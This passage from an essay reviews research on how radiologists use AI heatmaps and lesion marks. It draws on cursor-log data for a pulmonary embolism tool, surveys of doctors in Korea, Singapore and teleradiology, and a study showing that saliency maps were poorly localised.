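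The logs recorded whether the radiologist moved the cursor over this image. The median radiologist did so for 32% of alerts. The researchers divided radiologists into four groups by how often they moved the cursor over the image before signing the report.

| Group of radiologists | Average share of alerts with the cursor over the image | Agreement when the AI reported a clot |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 8.3% | 81% |
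| Second quarter | 17.8% | 88% |
| Third quarter | 26.3% | 91% |
| Highest quarter | 44.5% | 81% |

The two sets of figures don't quite match, because a median of 32% can't lie between the second and third groups. The samples differed slightly, and the researchers may have counted alerts differently. Either way, most alerts had no recorded look at the enlarged image. Some radiologists may still have seen the heatmap in the preview, and a cursor over the image doesn't prove that they studied it.

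Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists in the lowest group bypassed the tool and relied on their own reading, while those in the highest group examined its evidence and found reasons to reject some alerts. This would fit what happened in Urbanside's chest department. But the table compares different radiologists, and those who often disagreed with the AI may have opened the heatmap more often because they disagreed. A better test would compare each radiologist's decisions with and without viewing the heatmap, and check which rejections were right.

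Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the tool was usually right or become less critical, and the log data can't separate these explanations. Many who agreed with the AI may also have found the clot themselves rather than been persuaded by the alert, because for the median radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the scan was open.

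Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a rejected alert. The radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot on 65.4% of these scans and that there was one on 30.8%. The percentages come from only about 26 patients, and a clot on the second scan could have formed after the first. The rejections may therefore have been right more often than wrong, but the patients were too few and too unusual to estimate how often.

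### What doctors say they want from a mark

Doctors who use chest X-ray software say they want to see the locations of its findings. For *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2023) surveyed doctors at a Korean hospital that had used Lunit INSIGHT CXR since March 2020. Doctors there had to scroll down past the original radiograph to see the heatmap. Radiologists estimated that they consulted the AI's results for 82.5% of the radiographs they read, compared with 45.9% for other doctors.

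Of the 13 radiologists who completed the survey, 11 said lesion location was among the results they mainly consulted. Nine named the overall abnormality score, and only three named the score for each lesion. All 13 used the software to lower the risk of missing something, and none named help in telling diseases apart as a main advantage. These answers are more consistent with using the marks to see where to look than with using them as explanations.

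In the Korean survey, nine of the 13 radiologists preferred a greyscale heatmap, while 59% of the other doctors preferred colour. The survey didn't test whether anyone read images more accurately with the display they preferred. *It depends* (2024), a design study of AI in radiology, concludes that developers should adapt explanations to the user's expertise, the type of clinic and the situation.

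Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, interviewed 20 doctors at a Singapore clinic that used the same product to sort chest radiographs before a radiologist reported them. The doctors found the heatmap useful for locating a single abnormality, but one said that when the software found several, "the whole heat map lights up then I'm scratching my head". The doctors, who weren't radiologists, valued the tool more when they felt confident reading radiographs themselves.

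The clinic had lowered the software's threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 to miss fewer abnormalities. In an earlier local test, the lower threshold gave a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 71.7%. Over about ten weeks of use, the software classified 410 of 587 radiographs (69.8%) as abnormal. At the tested sensitivity and specificity, that share would require about 64% of the radiographs to be abnormal. Either most patients had some abnormality, perhaps a minor one, or the software raised more false alarms than in the test. The doctors did complain that it tended to "overcall".

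### Trust when the AI agrees

False alarms were also the main complaint in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026), a survey of 65 radiologists. They read head CT scans remotely with CINA, an Avicenna.ai product that overlays suspected bleeding on the scan. Only 12 found false alarms infrequent enough to be acceptable. In free-text comments, respondents blamed many of the false alarms on calcifications and image artefacts. They suggested more precise localization, and some wanted the tool removed.

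Thirty-three of the 65 said they trusted the AI when it agreed with their own interpretation, but only two did when it conflicted with their first impression. This could leave the AI little chance to correct anyone, although a radiologist who doesn't trust a conflicting result may still look at the marked area and then change the report, as Dr T did. The survey questions were about trust, so the answers don't show how often that happened.

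Twenty respondents said frequent false alarms from the AI made them second-guess their decisions, and 21 felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it. This legal worry may lead radiologists to raise more false alarms themselves, as happened in the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues when the AI's result stayed on file.

Only four of the 65 said they examined a scan less thoroughly after a negative AI result, but radiologists may not notice such a change in themselves. The Nottingham readers found fewer of the unmarked cancers when they used the software, which is a reason not to rely on self-reports about missed findings.

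By contrast, in the exploratory reader study *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, radiologists seemed to double-check both what the AI had marked and what it had left unmarked, which took extra time. The software was inaccurate enough to give them reason to check, and they might not do so with a more reliable product.

### Seven radiologists who distrusted the maps

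The harshest judgement of heatmaps comes from a study of a research prototype. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to recognise a group of muscle diseases on MRI. Seven radiologists were shown five of its saliency maps. Some found individual maps "fairly useful", but complaints were more common. They called maps "very broad and generic" and noted colour outside the relevant muscles. None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Five said they distrusted the model as a whole, and the other two leaned towards distrust.

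Their doubts about the maps were reasonable. On average, only about 30% of a map's total intensity lay inside the area a senior radiologist had outlined, ranging from 6% to 80%. The maps may also have failed to show which areas the model relied on. When the researchers blurred each image step by step, it made almost no difference to the model's predictions whether they started with the most or the least highlighted areas.

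The model classified about 95% of the images correctly in cross-validation. Poor maps may therefore have made radiologists distrust a model that was usually right. The study can't confirm this, because nobody rated the model without seeing its maps.

It is also unclear how far these complaints apply to hospital products. The prototype's maps came from a network trained to classify whole images, but the product studies seldom explain how the software makes its marks. Lebovitz and colleagues write that both cancer tools at Urbanside performed segmentation, which suggests trained marks but doesn't prove it. The developer of the embolism tool trained it on more than 15,000 scans with expert annotations, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues don't say whether the annotations included locations or how the tool computes its heatmap. The Korean survey identifies Lunit's network as a ResNet34 but doesn't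 describe the method behind the heatmap. Radiologists' opinions of these products therefore can't show whether they prefer trained marks to saliency maps.

### Stated preferences and measured effects

Radiologists may like marks even if the marks don't help them catch the AI's errors. The Korean radiologists wanted to see locations, but in the experiment by Senoner and colleagues, heatmaps made radiologists follow correct scores more often and overrule wrong ones less often. A radiologist could reasonably like these heatmaps, since the AI was usually right and the marks would often have helped. The few AI errors that the heatmaps made more convincing would be hard to notice in daily work, because nobody reveals the correct answer after each image.

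Radiologists' opinions of an AI product are more informative after long use, but interviews still can't count the false findings that radiologists accepted without realising it. For *Humans think outside the pixels* (2024), Engström and Viberg Johansson interviewed seven breast radiologists who used AI during a Swedish screening trial. In Uppsala University's *New study on radiologists' experiences of using AI to detect breast cancer* (2024), Viberg Johansson acknowledges that the study was small and took place at one workplace, but stresses that the radiologists had worked with the tool for a year. Such interviews can reveal frustrations that a short experiment would miss.

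In the Korean survey, 54 of the 91 doctors who completed it wanted the software to compare a radiograph with earlier ones, which would make its marks easier to check. A doctor in Singapore explained that when a patient's pneumonia was improving, the software still highlighted the area as abnormal. At Urbanside, Dr J became confident that a 3 mm lung nodule was benign after finding it was the same size on a scan from five years earlier.
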